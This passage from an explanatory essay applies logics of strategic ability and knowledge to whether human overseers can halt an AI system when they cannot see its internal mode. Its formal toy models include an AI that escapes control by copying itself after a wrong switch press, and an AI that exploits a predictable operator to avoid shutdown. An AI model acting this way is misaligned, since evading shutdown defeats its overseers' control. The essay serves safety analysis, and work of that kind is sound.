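# Imperfect information and whether humans know how to halt an AI system

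## What it means to say that humans can halt a system

Logics of strategic ability are formal languages for stating what people, machines or groups of them can bring about while others also act. Computer scientists began developing them in the late 1990s to specify systems with several independent parts, such as communication protocols and railway controllers. In such a language, "the operators can halt this AI system" is a formula that is either true or false in a given mathematical model of the operators and the system.

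To say that operators can halt a system may mean only that some course of action open to them would halt it. In a more demanding sense, it also means that they know which course of action that is. Operators who cannot see the system's internal state may be able to halt it only in the first sense. There may be a working stop procedure for every state the system could be in, but no way for the operators to tell which one would work in the present state.

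No published work seems to have applied these logics to the shutdown of a real AI system. *A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) comes closest. It presents a logic for stating what agents are unable to force, and its intended uses include AI safety. But the logic covers only a single step of play and does not model knowledge or shutdown. The halting models below are therefore new, adapted from published examples about other things, such as bank safes.

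### Games, strategies and time

In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman base their logic on the *concurrent game structure*. It has a finite set of states, a fixed number k of agents, and labels that mark which basic facts, such as "halted", are true in each state. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, whether human or software. In every state, each agent has at least one available action. All the agents choose at once, and their choices together determine the next state. This is written δ(q, α₁, …, αₖ) = q′, where q is the current state, α₁ to αₖ are the agents' actions, and q′ is the next state. Nothing in the structure is random. If the outside world affects the outcome, the modeller adds it as another agent.

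A *path* is an infinite sequence of states in which each state follows from the one before by some combination of actions. Because paths are infinite, a final state like "halted" leads back to itself.

A *strategy* is a rule that tells an agent which action to take in every situation. Alur and colleagues let the rule depend on the whole history of play. Jamroga and Ågotnes, in *Constructive Knowledge*, let it depend only on the current state, which makes the agent memoryless. The choice makes no difference in the basic logic, because an agent who sees the full state and can reach a goal with memory can also reach it without memory. It matters when agents see only part of the state.

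A *coalition* is a group of agents whose joint ability a formula describes. Take a coalition A, fix one strategy for each member, and let everybody else do whatever they like. From a state q this leaves a set of possible paths. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true at q when

*there is* a choice of strategies for A such that *every* path in that set satisfies ψ.

Alur and colleagues also explain this as a contest. In each round, a protagonist picks the actions of A's members, and then an antagonist picks everyone else's. A has the ability if the protagonist can win however the antagonist plays. Since the antagonist moves second, a plan that works only when the others happen to choose badly does not show that A has the ability.

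The ψ part describes how things go over time, using a small stock of temporal operators. With H for the human overseers:

- X is "next". ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X halted means that the humans can halt the system in one step.
- F is "eventually", which includes now. ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted means that the humans have a strategy after which the system halts sooner or later, whatever it does.
- G is "always", meaning now and in every later state. ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G ¬halted means that the humans can keep the system running for ever (¬ is "not").
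- U is "until". ⟨⟨H⟩⟩(¬harm U halted) means that the humans can halt the system, and that no harm occurs before they do.

The formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted is the *halting property*, and most of the cases below are about whether it holds and in which sense.

The logic with these operators is alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur and two colleagues presented at a computer science symposium in 1997 and published in full in 2002. They wanted to describe open systems, whose behaviour depends partly on an environment that the designer doesn't control. The best-known older logic for branching futures, computation tree logic (CTL), can express only what happens "on every path" or "on some path", and neither fits a shutdown claim. "On every path the system halts" is far too strong, since it would mean that nobody could keep the system running even if they wanted to. "On some path the system halts"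 is too weak, because it is true even if the system can be halted only with its own cooperation, such as by obeying a request. Alur and colleagues call this weaker kind "collaborative possibility". ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ expresses what they call "adversarial possibility", which is the relevant kind for a system that might resist being stopped.

CTL's two path quantifiers are special cases of ATL's ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. If A contains every agent, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means "on some path", because all the agents together can choose any path. If A is empty, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ is written ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ and means "on every path", because A has no agents to influence which path is taken.

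### Two modes, two switches

Here is the model that later sections vary. An AI system runs in mode 1 or in mode 2. A human, H, sits at a panel with two switches and may press switch 1, press switch 2, or wait. The switch that matches the mode halts the system. The wrong switch puts the system out of reach for good (one might imagine that it triggers a copy to a machine nobody controls). The AI has a single action, which is to carry on, so H's choice alone decides what happens next:

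| Current state | H presses switch 1 | H presses switch 2 | H waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode 1 | halted | out of reach | mode 1 |
| Mode 2 | out of reach | halted | mode 2 |
| Halted | halted | halted | halted |
| Out of reach | out of reach | out of reach | out of reach |

The pattern comes from an example by Jamroga and Ågotnes in which a banker sets the code of a safe to 0 or 1 and a robber types a digit. The right digit opens the safe, and the wrong one locks the robber in the vault.

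Suppose the panel displays the current mode. To show that the halting property is true, we only need to find one strategy and check its paths. Let H press switch 1 in mode 1, press switch 2 in mode 2, and wait in the other two states.

In mode 1, the strategy picks switch 1, and the table gives "halted" as the next state. The system then stays halted. Because the AI has no alternative action, the only path compatible with the strategy is mode 1, halted, halted, and so on. This path contains a halted state, so F halted is true of every path in the set, and ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted is true in mode 1. In mode 2, the same strategy picks switch 2 and produces the path mode 2, halted, halted, and so on, so ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted is true there as well. H can halt the system in one step from either mode, so the stronger formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X halted also holds in both.

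The property is trivially true in the state "halted", because "eventually" includes now. It is false in the state "out of reach", where every action leads back to the same state, so no strategy can halt the system.

If the AI can change mode, whether H can halt it depends on timing. If a switch acts on the mode in force when H presses it, the argument above still holds, because any change comes too late. If the AI can change mode at the same instant and the *new* mode is the one that counts, H loses the ability to halt it, since whichever switch H presses, the AI has a choice of mode that makes it the wrong one. Yet the AI can't guarantee that it will keep running either, because for each mode it might choose, there is a switch that would halt it. Wang uses this pattern, familiar from the game of matching pennies, to prove that one side's inability to force an outcome does not give the other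 side the ability to prevent it. The problem comes from simultaneous moves, so a perfect view of the current state would not solve it. The basic model avoids this problem by keeping the mode fixed.

### Keeping the option open

The halting property is about whether humans are able to halt the system, and they can fail to do so even when they are able. In mode 1, the property holds even if H then waits forever or presses switch 2 by mistake. It also applies to only one state, so H's ability to halt the system now tells us little about whether H will be able to halt it next week.

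A stronger property is therefore needed: ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted. It means that on every path (⟨⟨∅⟩⟩), at every point along it (G), the humans have a strategy that halts the system (⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted), so halting stays possible in every state that play could reach. Alur and colleagues already used formulas of this form, one to state that a processor is never permanently shut out of a memory cell, and another to require that the controller of a railway crossing can always clear a train from the gate within a single step.

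The two-switch model fails this test even when H can see the mode, because "every path" includes the paths on which H makes a mistake. Pressing switch 2 in mode 1 leads to "out of reach", where the halting property is false. A weaker formula, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted, does hold. It means that H can keep the option of halting open forever, which H can do here by waiting. A stop control that satisfies only the weaker formula needs an operator who makes no mistakes, whereas one that satisfies the stronger formula tolerates operator error. To get the stronger property here, an engineer would have to change the table so that the wrong switch does nothing.

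Interest in this property for AI is mostly about agents, which are systems that take actions over long stretches with little supervision. People need to be able to stop an agent throughout its operation, not just on the day it launches. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptibility among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the document, which also treats AI systems' ability to undermine human control as a present problem for safety testing and an early warning of worse problems. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, and the document's stated priority there is that systems and processes "remain accessible and controllable". People who called for AI kill switches in 2026 wanted something similar.

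The formula may not capture all of that wish, because "eventually" sets no deadline. A system that the humans can halt only after a million further steps satisfies ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted at each of those steps, whatever damage it does on the way. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents may work at superhuman speed and scale, and that kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective against them. Someone who cares about the damage needs ⟨⟨H⟩⟩(¬harm U halted) instead, and also needs to know how long a step lasts in real time, which the logic does not specify. A system that lacks the halting property is beyond human control in a very plain sense, but the property is best thought of as a minimum, because a system can have it and still be dangerous.

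### What the human can tell apart

All of this assumed that H sees which state the system is in. To drop this assumption, logicians add a relation between states to the model for each agent. They write q ∼ₕ q′, and call the two states *indistinguishable* for H, when H cannot tell in q whether the system is in q or q′. The relation divides the states into groups that look alike to H, which game theorists call information sets. H can tell which group the system is in but not which state within that group. With full observation, each group contains one state.

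Modellers usually require that an agent have the same actions available in any two states that look the same to it. Otherwise the agent could tell the states apart by checking which actions are available. The switch panel meets this requirement because it offers the same three choices in both modes.

The formula Kₕφ, read "H knows that φ", is true at q when φ is true in every state that H cannot distinguish from q. Since q is itself one of those states, nobody in these models knows anything false. This definition of knowledge is strict and does not use probabilities. An operator who is 99% sure that the system is in mode 1 does not know it if the system is in mode 2 in even one of the states the operator cannot distinguish from the actual one.

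Van der Hoek and Wooldridge combined K with ATL's strategic operators in one language, alternating-time temporal epistemic logic (ATEL). They used it in *Tractable Multiagent Planning for Epistemic Goals* to ask how a group might plan to bring about a state of knowledge. They then developed the logic at length in *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time* (2003). One of their formulas is Kₐφ → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F K_bφ, which means that if a knows something, a can see to it that b eventually knows it too. They also wanted to express what an agent must know to carry out a plan. They point out that to be able to open a safe some day, a person needn't know the combination today, as long as they know it when the time comes.

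ATEL took over ATL's notion of strategy without change, and this caused trouble. A strategy in ATL is any function from situations to actions. That includes functions that tell an agent to react to differences the agent cannot see. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge noticed the problem. They wrote down the condition that an agent should make the same choice in indistinguishable states, and remarked that it seemed to have no counterpart in the language of ATEL. Later authors built the condition into the definition of a strategy. A strategy s is *uniform* if

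q ∼ₐ q′ implies s(q) = s(q′),

that is, if it prescribes the same action in all states that agent a cannot tell apart. A coalition's strategy is uniform when each member's part of it is.

For example, this rules out some strategies for a walker at an unmarked fork, where one road leads to the village and the other into a marsh. "Take the road that leads to the village" would work, but the walker can't follow it because nothing about the fork reveals which road that is. "Take the left road" is uniform, and if the village is in fact on the left, it works. The walker can even work out that some uniform strategy works, since one of the two roads leads to the village. But the walker still doesn't know which road to take, although a farmer who lives nearby does.

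Philosophers describe the walker's knowledge that *some* road leads to the village as *de dicto*, and the farmer's knowledge that a *particular* road leads there as *de re*. Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, makes the same distinction for a team of robots in a burning house. He treats it as three separate requirements that the robots can rescue everyone, that they know they can, and that they know how to do it.

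In the formal definitions the difference comes down to the order of two phrases. H knows de dicto how things stand if *for every* state that looks like the actual one *there is* a uniform strategy that halts the system from it. H knows de re if *there is* a uniform strategy that halts the system *from every* such state. Jamroga and Ågotnes arrange these notions, with two weaker ones, in a scale. Applied to halting, and with the strongest at the top, it looks like this:

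| What H has | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Knowledge de re, or *subjective ability* | One uniform strategy halts the system from every state that looks like the actual one |
| Knowledge de dicto | From every state that looks like the actual one, some uniform strategy halts the system, possibly a different one each time |
| *Objective ability* | Some uniform strategy halts the system from the actual state |
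| A successful pattern of behaviour | Some strategy, uniform or not, halts the system from the actual state |

Each row implies the rows beneath it, but no row implies a row above it. With full observation the four rows are equivalent, because every strategy is then uniform and the actual state is the only one to consider. The proof for the two switches therefore did not need to distinguish them.

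The gap between the bottom row and objective ability is the least obvious. Suppose the road to the village has two forks that look exactly alike, and the walker must go left at one and right at the other. That pattern of turns leads to the village, but no uniform strategy produces it, because a walker with no memory has to do the same thing at both forks. Plain ATL and ATEL express only the bottom row, as Jamroga and Ågotnes complain.

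Restricting ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ to uniform strategies and writing Kₕ in front, as in Kₕ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted, expresses knowledge de dicto rather than the knowledge de re in the top row. The formula requires only that H have a strategy that works in each of the states that look alike to H, and the strategy may differ from state to state. To express knowledge de re, Jamroga and Ågotnes evaluate formulas over whole sets of states and add an operator for what they call constructive knowledge, after the school of mathematics in which proving that something exists means producing it. H has constructive knowledge of how to halt the system if H can present one strategy that works for the entire set.

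## A stop control whose right setting is hidden

The bank safe mentioned earlier shows what goes wrong when a logic lets people react to things they cannot see. Schobbens (2004), in *Alternating-Time Logic with Imperfect Recall*, used a version of the example, and Jamroga and Ågotnes adapted it. In their model, the banker first chooses a code, which leads to the state "code 0" or "code 1". The robber, who can't tell these two states apart, then types a digit, which leads to "open" or "jail".

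Intuitively, this robber has no reliable way to open the safe. But in ATEL, which adds knowledge to ATL, the formula ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open, where r is the robber, is true at the start. It is true because ATEL allows a strategy that the robber has no way of following, which is to wait while the banker sets the code, then type 0 if the code is 0 and 1 if it is 1.

Adding the robber's knowledge to the formula does not help. The formula Kᵣ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open, "the robber knows that he can open the safe", is also true, because the same unusable strategy makes ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open true in every state that the robber considers possible. So in ATEL the robber counts as having an ability he lacks, and as knowing he has it. Jamroga and Ågotnes call this a fundamental problem with the logic.

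### The switch panel with its display dark

Two changes turn the switch panel from the previous section into the same kind of problem. The display goes dark, so mode 1 and mode 2 look the same to the human operator, H. The model also gets a new first state, "start", in which the AI picks its mode while H can only wait. After that, the mode stays fixed and the switches work as before. H can still see whether the AI has picked a mode, and whether the system has halted or escaped.

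Once the AI has picked, H has three options (switch 1, switch 2, or wait), so there are nine ways to assign an option to each of the two modes. Exactly one assignment halts the system in both modes: switch 1 in mode 1 and switch 2 in mode 2. It is not one of the three uniform assignments, in which H does the same thing in both modes (always press switch 1, always press switch 2, or always wait).

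Under plain ATL this doesn't matter. The winning assignment counts as a strategy, so ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted is true at the start and in both modes. It is then true in every state that H considers possible, so Kₕ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted is true too.

Objective ability requires a uniform strategy that works from the actual state. No such strategy exists at the start, because the AI may pick mode 2 if H plans to press switch 1, and mode 1 if H plans to press switch 2. In mode 1, however, the uniform strategy "always press switch 1" halts the system, and in mode 2 "always press switch 2" does. Subjective ability requires one uniform strategy that works from every state H considers possible. In either mode, H considers both modes possible, and none of the three uniform strategies works from both.

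| Can H halt the system? | At the start | In mode 1 | In mode 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATL: some strategy works, uniform or not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ATL with K: H knows that the line above is true | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Objective ability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Subjective ability | No | No | No |

Only the bottom row matches what we would say about a person in front of a dark panel. Giving H a memory would not change that row, because H learns nothing new by waiting and a wrong press is final.

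The top row is still useful because it shows what H could do with the display switched on. If the ATL formula were false, no information would help, and the engineers would have to change the controls. Here the formula is true but H lacks subjective ability, so information alone would solve the problem.

### An ability that appears by waiting

The odd row in the table is the one for objective ability, which changes from no to yes when the AI picks its mode. H has learned nothing at that moment except that the AI has picked. In symbols, this is true at the start:

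¬⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted ∧ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted

H cannot halt the system at first, but whatever anybody does, H will be able to halt it one step later. Jamroga and Ågotnes find the same pattern in the safe, where the robber has no strategy at first but only has to wait a moment to "magically" get one.

This happens because ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ treats the AI's future choices differently from its past ones. At the start, the AI has not yet chosen a mode, so H's strategy has to work in both. Once the AI has chosen, the mode is part of the actual state, which objective ability takes as given. In mode 1, "always press switch 1" passes even though it would have failed in mode 2, because no path from mode 1 runs through mode 2.

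The operator faces the same problem whether the AI is about to pick its mode or picked it yesterday. Subjective ability is the same in both cases because it requires a strategy that works from every state the AI's past choices might have led to.

This pattern cannot occur in plain ATL. There, an agent has a strategy to reach a goal eventually exactly when it is already at the goal or can move, in one step, to a state where it has such a strategy. Jamroga and Ågotnes point out that this equivalence fails for uniform strategies. The strategy that works in mode 1 and the one that works in mode 2 are both uniform, but they don't combine into a single uniform strategy that H could adopt at the start.

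The timing of a check could mislead a safety assessor. Under the objective reading, a running system has the halting property at any point after the AI has picked its mode, even if the panel is dark. Adding a requirement that H know this would not expose the mistake, because in mode 1 H can work out that a uniform halting strategy exists whichever mode the system is in. Even "H knows that H has objective ability" is therefore true. Jamroga and Ågotnes make the same point with a safe whose code the banker has already set to 23087. "Type 23087" is a uniform strategy that opens the safe, and the robber knows that such a strategy exists, but not which one it is.

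### Repairing the logic

The repairs all keep the requirement of uniformity. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2019) write in *Decidable Model Checking with Uniform Strategies* that real agents can only select actions on the basis of the information they have. Each repair adds, in its own way, the requirement that the agent be able to recognise that the strategy works.

Schobbens changes the meaning of ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ itself. He separates what agents see from what they remember, and treats these as independent choices for the modeller. That gives four logics, which he labels with a capital I or small i for perfect or imperfect information, and a capital R or small r for perfect or imperfect recall. Original ATL is the version with two capitals. In the version with two small letters, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ᵢᵣF halted is true in a state q when

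H has a single uniform, memoryless strategy that reaches "halted" along every path from every state that looks like q to H.

For a single operator this is subjective ability, so the formula is correctly false at the start and in both modes. Jamroga and Ågotnes praise the simplicity of this logic and regard it as the minimal core for reasoning about ability under imperfect information. But it has no separate operator for objective ability, so it is awkward for describing the problem with the dark panel, which is that a working strategy exists but H can't identify it.

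*Agents that Know How to Play* (Jamroga and van der Hoek, 2004) distinguishes an agent who knows that he has a suitable strategy from one who knows the strategy itself, and proposes two new logics to express both. One is for agents with limited memory, and the other can also handle perfect recall and statements about the past. Jamroga and van der Hoek also ask that a model give an agent the same powers of observation when determining what the agent knows as when determining which strategies the agent can use. If H can remember earlier observations when choosing an action, H should also be able to remember them when we ask what H knows.

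In alternating-time observational temporal logic (ATOL), the simpler of Jamroga and van der Hoek's logics, a subscript on the strategic operator states who must be able to identify the strategy. In a later notation, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ with the subscript K(H) means that H has a uniform strategy and can identify it. With the subscript K(M), where M is the system's maker, it means that H can carry out the strategy and M can identify it. This notation is precise but clumsy, since every combination of people and kinds of knowledge needs its own operator. In *Strategic Ability under Uncertainty*, Jamroga and van der Hoek called their original notation "rather unfortunate" and began looking for a version in which ordinary knowledge operators could be combined with ⟨⟨H⟩⟩.

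#### Seeing to it that the system halts

*Knowing How to Play* (Herzig and Troquard, 2006) starts from the logic of "seeing to it that", or STIT, which philosophers of action developed. ATL's ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ combines "there is a choice" and "it guarantees the result" in one operator, while STIT has an operator for each. ◇ means that something is possible at this moment, and Stitₐφ means that agent a's current choice ensures φ.

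Herzig and Troquard give the example of a blind person in a room with a lamp. The person can toggle the switch or leave it alone, and doesn't know whether the lamp is on. The person knows that one of these actions will leave the lamp on, but not which one. ATEL can express the first fact but not the second. Herzig and Troquard add an operator Kstitₐφ, which means that a *knows* that the current choice ensures φ. It is true when φ results from the same type of action in every situation that a cannot tell from the actual one. Knowing how to have light in the next step is then written ◇KstitₐX light, which means that the agent could make a choice and know, in making it, that light will follow. This formula is false for the blind person.

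The separation also makes it possible to describe luck. Suppose the system is in mode 1 and H guesses and presses switch 1. Then StitₕX halted is true because H's choice ensures that the system halts, but KstitₕX halted is false because the same press in mode 2 would have let the system escape. ATL cannot express this difference, since its formulas describe what agents could do rather than what they are doing.

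*A Normal Simulation of Coalition Logic and an Epistemic Extension*, a later paper by Broersen, Herzig and Troquard, compares two versions of the room. Ann, who is blind, wants the light on. In one version she has a button that starts a timer, and pushing it leaves the light on whether or not it was on before. In the other she has a toggle switch. She can't tell in either version whether the light is already on, but she knows how to get light only with the button. A hidden state causes trouble only when the right action depends on it. The switch panel could therefore do without a display if the engineers wired one button to halt the system in either mode.

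Broersen and colleagues also object to the repairs based on ATL, which identify actions by name and require states that look alike to offer the same action names. Suppose a modeller renames Ann's toggle "put the light on" when the light is off and "put the light off" when it is on. Nothing in the room has changed, but the two states now offer differently named actions, so the modeller has to treat them as distinguishable, and the model no longer represents Ann's uncertainty. Their own logic avoids this by defining what Ann can tell apart over pairs of a state and an action, without using the actions' names.

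A careless choice of action names could also give the wrong result for the panel. If the actions are called "press the matching switch" and "press the other switch", both are available in both modes. "Always press the matching switch" then passes as a uniform strategy, and H appears to know how to halt the system while the display is still dark. Herzig and Troquard sensibly suggest counting two actions as the same type when the bodily movement is the same. Reaching for the left switch and reaching for the right one are different movements, whatever a manual calls them. Readers of a formal claim that operators can halt a system should check how the model describes the operators' actions.

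#### One strategy for a whole set of states

Jamroga and Ågotnes's own solution is the constructive knowledge introduced earlier, which relies on evaluating formulas over *sets* of states. The formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted is true of a set Q when a single uniform strategy halts the system from every state in Q. The ordinary knowledge operator, Kₕ, evaluates a formula separately at each state that H considers possible, while the constructive operator, 𝕂ₕ, evaluates it over all of those states together.

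Suppose the system is in mode 1, so that H considers both modes possible. The formula Kₕ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted is true because we check each mode by itself, and "always press switch 1" works in mode 1 while "always press switch 2" works in mode 2. The formula 𝕂ₕ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted differs only in its knowledge operator, but it is false because we check the set {mode 1, mode 2} as a whole, and no single strategy works in both modes.

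Because the logical operators combine freely, the language can express distinctions that would matter to an inspector, I. The formula Kᵢ𝕂ₕ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted means that the inspector knows that H knows how to halt the system. The formula 𝕂ᵢ𝕂ₕ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted means that the inspector can also point to a strategy that H knows to work. An inspector who has heard from a reliable colleague that the human operators are competent might have the first kind of knowledge but not the second.

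However, negation has an odd consequence when formulas are evaluated over sets of states. "The system is in mode 1" is false of the set {mode 1, mode 2} because it fails for one member, so "the system is *not* in mode 1" is true of that set. When the system is in mode 1, H therefore has constructive "knowledge" of the false claim that it is not in mode 1. Jamroga and Ågotnes show that constructive knowledge, unlike ordinary knowledge, does not in general guarantee truth, and that restricting where negation may appear restores the guarantee. This problem does not affect halting formulas like the ones above.

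### De dicto and de re side by side

The difference between knowing that some strategy works and knowing which one works is easiest to see in a language with names for strategies. Knight and Maubert (2019), in *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic*, use one. In it, ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ means "there is a strategy x", and (H, x) means "let H follow x". A means "on every path". Uniformity is not part of the definition of a strategy but a condition that one can write into the formula or leave out. Objective ability is then

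⟨⟨x⟩⟩(H, x)(uniform ∧ AF halted)

Without the word "uniform", the formula expresses the ATL reading. With Kₕ at the very front it expresses knowledge de dicto, and with Kₕ just after ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ it expresses knowledge de re. Here are both kinds of knowledge in three of the logics:

| Logic | H knows that some strategy works (de dicto) | H knows which strategy works (de re) |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy logic with knowledge | Kₕ⟨⟨x⟩⟩(H, x)(uniform ∧ AF halted) | ⟨⟨x⟩⟩Kₕ(H, x)(uniform ∧ AF halted) |
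| STIT with knowledge, for one step | Kₕ◇StitₕX halted | ◇KstitₕX halted |
| Constructive knowledge | Kₕ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted | 𝕂ₕ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted |

In the top two rows, the formulas differ in whether the knowledge or the choice of a strategy comes first. In the bottom row, the order stays the same but the knowledge operator changes. In modes 1 and 2, all the formulas in the middle column are true and all those in the right-hand column are false.

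### What the AI can and cannot prevent

Even if H doesn't know how to halt the system, the AI may be unable to keep itself running. The AI has that power when ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G ¬halted is true, meaning that it has a strategy that prevents a halt whatever H does. At the start, the AI can pick mode 1 or mode 2, but H may then press the switch with the same number, and the AI has no later move that affects the outcome. The formula is therefore false at the start and in both modes, and true only when the system is already out of reach.

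Wang uses the matching-pennies game described earlier to prove the general point for players who move simultaneously, but does not cover cases in which agents merely do not know what they can do. In the panel model, the AI moves first and H moves second, but H cannot see the AI's move, which has much the same effect as moving at the same time.

What H does have is a guess. Jamroga and Ågotnes mention a logic with an operator for exactly this situation, in which the agent has a strategy that works from at least one of the states it considers possible. To say how good the guess is, we need probabilities, which none of these logics contain. Suppose there are n modes and n switches, with one matching switch for each mode. Let the AI pick mode i with probability pᵢ, and let H press switch i with probability hᵢ, independently. The chance that H halts the system is

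p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

If H chooses a switch at random, with probability 1/n each, the chance of success is (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n, which is 1/n whatever the AI does. With two switches the chance is 1/2, and with a five-digit code, as in the informal version of the safe, it is 1 in 100,000. If the AI picks its own mode at random, H cannot do better than this. But if H has a habit that the AI can predict, such as always trying switch 1 first, the AI can reduce the chance to zero, so H's choice must be truly random.

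H lacks the subjective ability to stop the AI whether there are two switches or 100,000, so subjective ability is a poor measure of how much danger the operators are in. The AI cannot guarantee its own survival, but this is little comfort because it is just as true when H's chance of stopping the AI is negligible.

Guessing is also risky, because a wrong guess loses the system for good. Suppose a halted system is worth 1 to H, an escaped one 0, and one that is still running but within reach some amount v in between. A random guess among n switches is worth 1/n on average, so H should guess only if v is less than 1/n. With two switches, H should guess only if the running system is closer in value to an escaped one than to a halted one.

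Jamroga's *On the Relationship between Playing Rationally and Knowing how to Play* (2006) shows that a single rational player knows that he will succeed if and only if he knows how to play. One strategy dominates another if it works in every possible state where the other works and in at least one more, and a rational player avoids dominated strategies. On the panel, waiting forever never halts the system, so pressing either switch dominates it. A rational operator in this sense must press a switch and may press the wrong one, which agrees with the verdict that H doesn't know how to halt the system. But the definition counts only successes and doesn't distinguish a system that is still running from one that has escaped, so it rules out waiting even though a careful operator might well choose to wait.

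### When somebody else knows the right switch

One objection is that a system's designers normally write the stop procedure, and operators just follow it. On this view, H should need only objective ability, meaning that a procedure exists which H can carry out. Whether H understands why the procedure works seems irrelevant.

Jamroga and Ågotnes accept a version of this. A company that wants to start production may hire consultants to work out a plan, and the plan is good enough if the consultants can identify it and the company's staff can execute it. ATOL allows for the same division of labour. For the panel, with M as the maker, the claim would be

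𝕂ₘ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted

or "M can identify a strategy with which H halts the system". The strategy must be uniform for H, who has to carry it out, and it must work from every state that *M* considers possible. If the system is in mode 1 and M can see this, the formula is true, because M can simply tell H to press switch 1. If M cannot see the mode either, it is false. H has objective ability in both cases, so objective ability cannot be what makes the procedure available. Somebody has to know the mode.

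M also has to know it at the right time. At the start, the formula is false even if M sees everything, since no uniform strategy for H works against both of the AI's possible picks. One step later it is true. So a manual printed before the AI picks its mode cannot contain the right instruction, but H can get it by telephone afterwards. In Jamroga and Ågotnes's market example, the company cannot tell a bad market from a good one. In a bad market it ought to wait and then start producing, but a company with no memory can't follow that plan when both moments look the same to it. Its consultants can solve the problem only if the company calls them again after the market has changed.

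The objection is right about a system whose mode the maker sets at the factory and never changes. The maker can then label the correct switch, and the operator, H, doesn't need to know why it is correct. But the label works by giving H information. If H reads it and has reason to trust it, H can rule out the other mode and then has subjective ability as well. Duijf and Broersen (2016) similarly examine how strategic knowledge is distributed among the people who need it.

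The objector could reasonably ask for something stronger than a maker who knows the answer today. Jamroga and Ågotnes's language has a formula for one agent knowing how to *maintain* another's know-how:

𝕂ₘ⟨⟨M⟩⟩G𝕂ₕ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted

The formula means that M has an identifiable way to ensure that H always knows how to halt the system, whatever anyone else, including H, does. It would be false as long as a wrong press puts the system out of reach, because H could press the wrong switch by mistake and lose the ability to halt the system, even with a working display. To make the formula true, the maker would have to show H the mode and also make the wrong switch harmless.

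## Several overseers who each see part of the system

The cases so far involve one person who either sees the system's mode or doesn't. A large system is more likely to have several overseers who each see part of it. One team might watch the network traffic while another reads the system's internal signals.

Suppose the AI picks one of four modes, 00, 01, 10 or 11, and then stays in it. Four switches have the same labels and work as before. A wrong press puts the system out of reach even if somebody presses the right switch at the same moment. Overseer L sees only the left digit of the mode, and overseer R sees only the right. Each may press any switch or wait.

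Suppose the mode is 01. L sees a 0 on the left, so the mode could be 00 or 01. These need different switches, so L alone has no uniform strategy that works in both. R sees a 1 on the right, so the mode could be 01 or 11, and R has the same problem. In symbols, 𝕂ₗ⟨⟨L⟩⟩F halted and 𝕂ᵣ⟨⟨R⟩⟩F halted are both false, and they are false in the other three modes too. But if L tells R that the left digit is 0, R can rule out 11 and press switch 01.

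### Three kinds of group knowledge

Logicians distinguish several ways in which a group can know something:

- *Everybody knows* it if each member knows it.
- It is *distributed knowledge* if the members would know it after pooling their information.
- It is *common knowledge* if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end.

Jamroga and Ågotnes give each kind of group knowledge a constructive version, written 𝔼, 𝔻 and ℂ, in which one joint strategy has to work from every state in a set. For 𝔼, the set contains every state that at least one member considers possible. For 𝔻, it contains only the states that no member can rule out. For ℂ, it contains every state that can be reached by a chain of steps, each going from one state to another that some member would consider possible there. When the mode is 01, the set for ℂ includes 10, even though both overseers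 can rule 10 out, because L considers 00 possible, and in mode 00 R would consider 10 possible.

| Halting formula | Modes in which one joint strategy must work | True in mode 01? |
|---|---|---|
| 𝔻ₗᵣ⟨⟨L,R⟩⟩F halted | 01 | Yes |
| 𝔼ₗᵣ⟨⟨L,R⟩⟩F halted | 00, 01, 11 | No |
| ℂₗᵣ⟨⟨L,R⟩⟩F halted | 00, 01, 10, 11 | No |

The formula Cₗᵣ⟨⟨L,R⟩⟩F halted is true under ordinary common knowledge, which checks each state separately, because each mode has a switch that works. So L and R can have common knowledge that a halting strategy exists while neither knows which strategy it is.

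In the middle row of the table, L knows a plan for the pair in which L waits and R presses 00 or 01 according to the right digit, which R sees. This plan works in both modes that L considers possible, so 𝕂ₗ⟨⟨L,R⟩⟩F halted is true. R also knows a plan that works, in which R waits and L presses 01 or 11 according to the left digit. But the two plans differ, and no single plan works in all three modes in the row. If each overseer carries out their own part of the plan they know, both wait and the system keeps running.

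Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a similar situation in a card game, where two robots try to win together but each sees only its own card. After one of the possible deals, the robots can find a winning strategy by pooling what they see. One robot could also act as "boss" and point out a strategy to the other. But there is no strategy that both robots know will win.

An engineer could solve the problem by replacing the panel's four switches with two dials, one that only L can set and one that only R can set. The panel would act once both dials are set, and the overseers would still need no way to talk. L copies the left digit and R copies the right one. This joint strategy is uniform and works in every mode, so ℂₗᵣ⟨⟨L,R⟩⟩F halted is now true. Neither overseer has learned anything new, but the controls now match what each of them can see. But either overseer can prevent a halt by doing nothing.

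### Agreeing on the same plan

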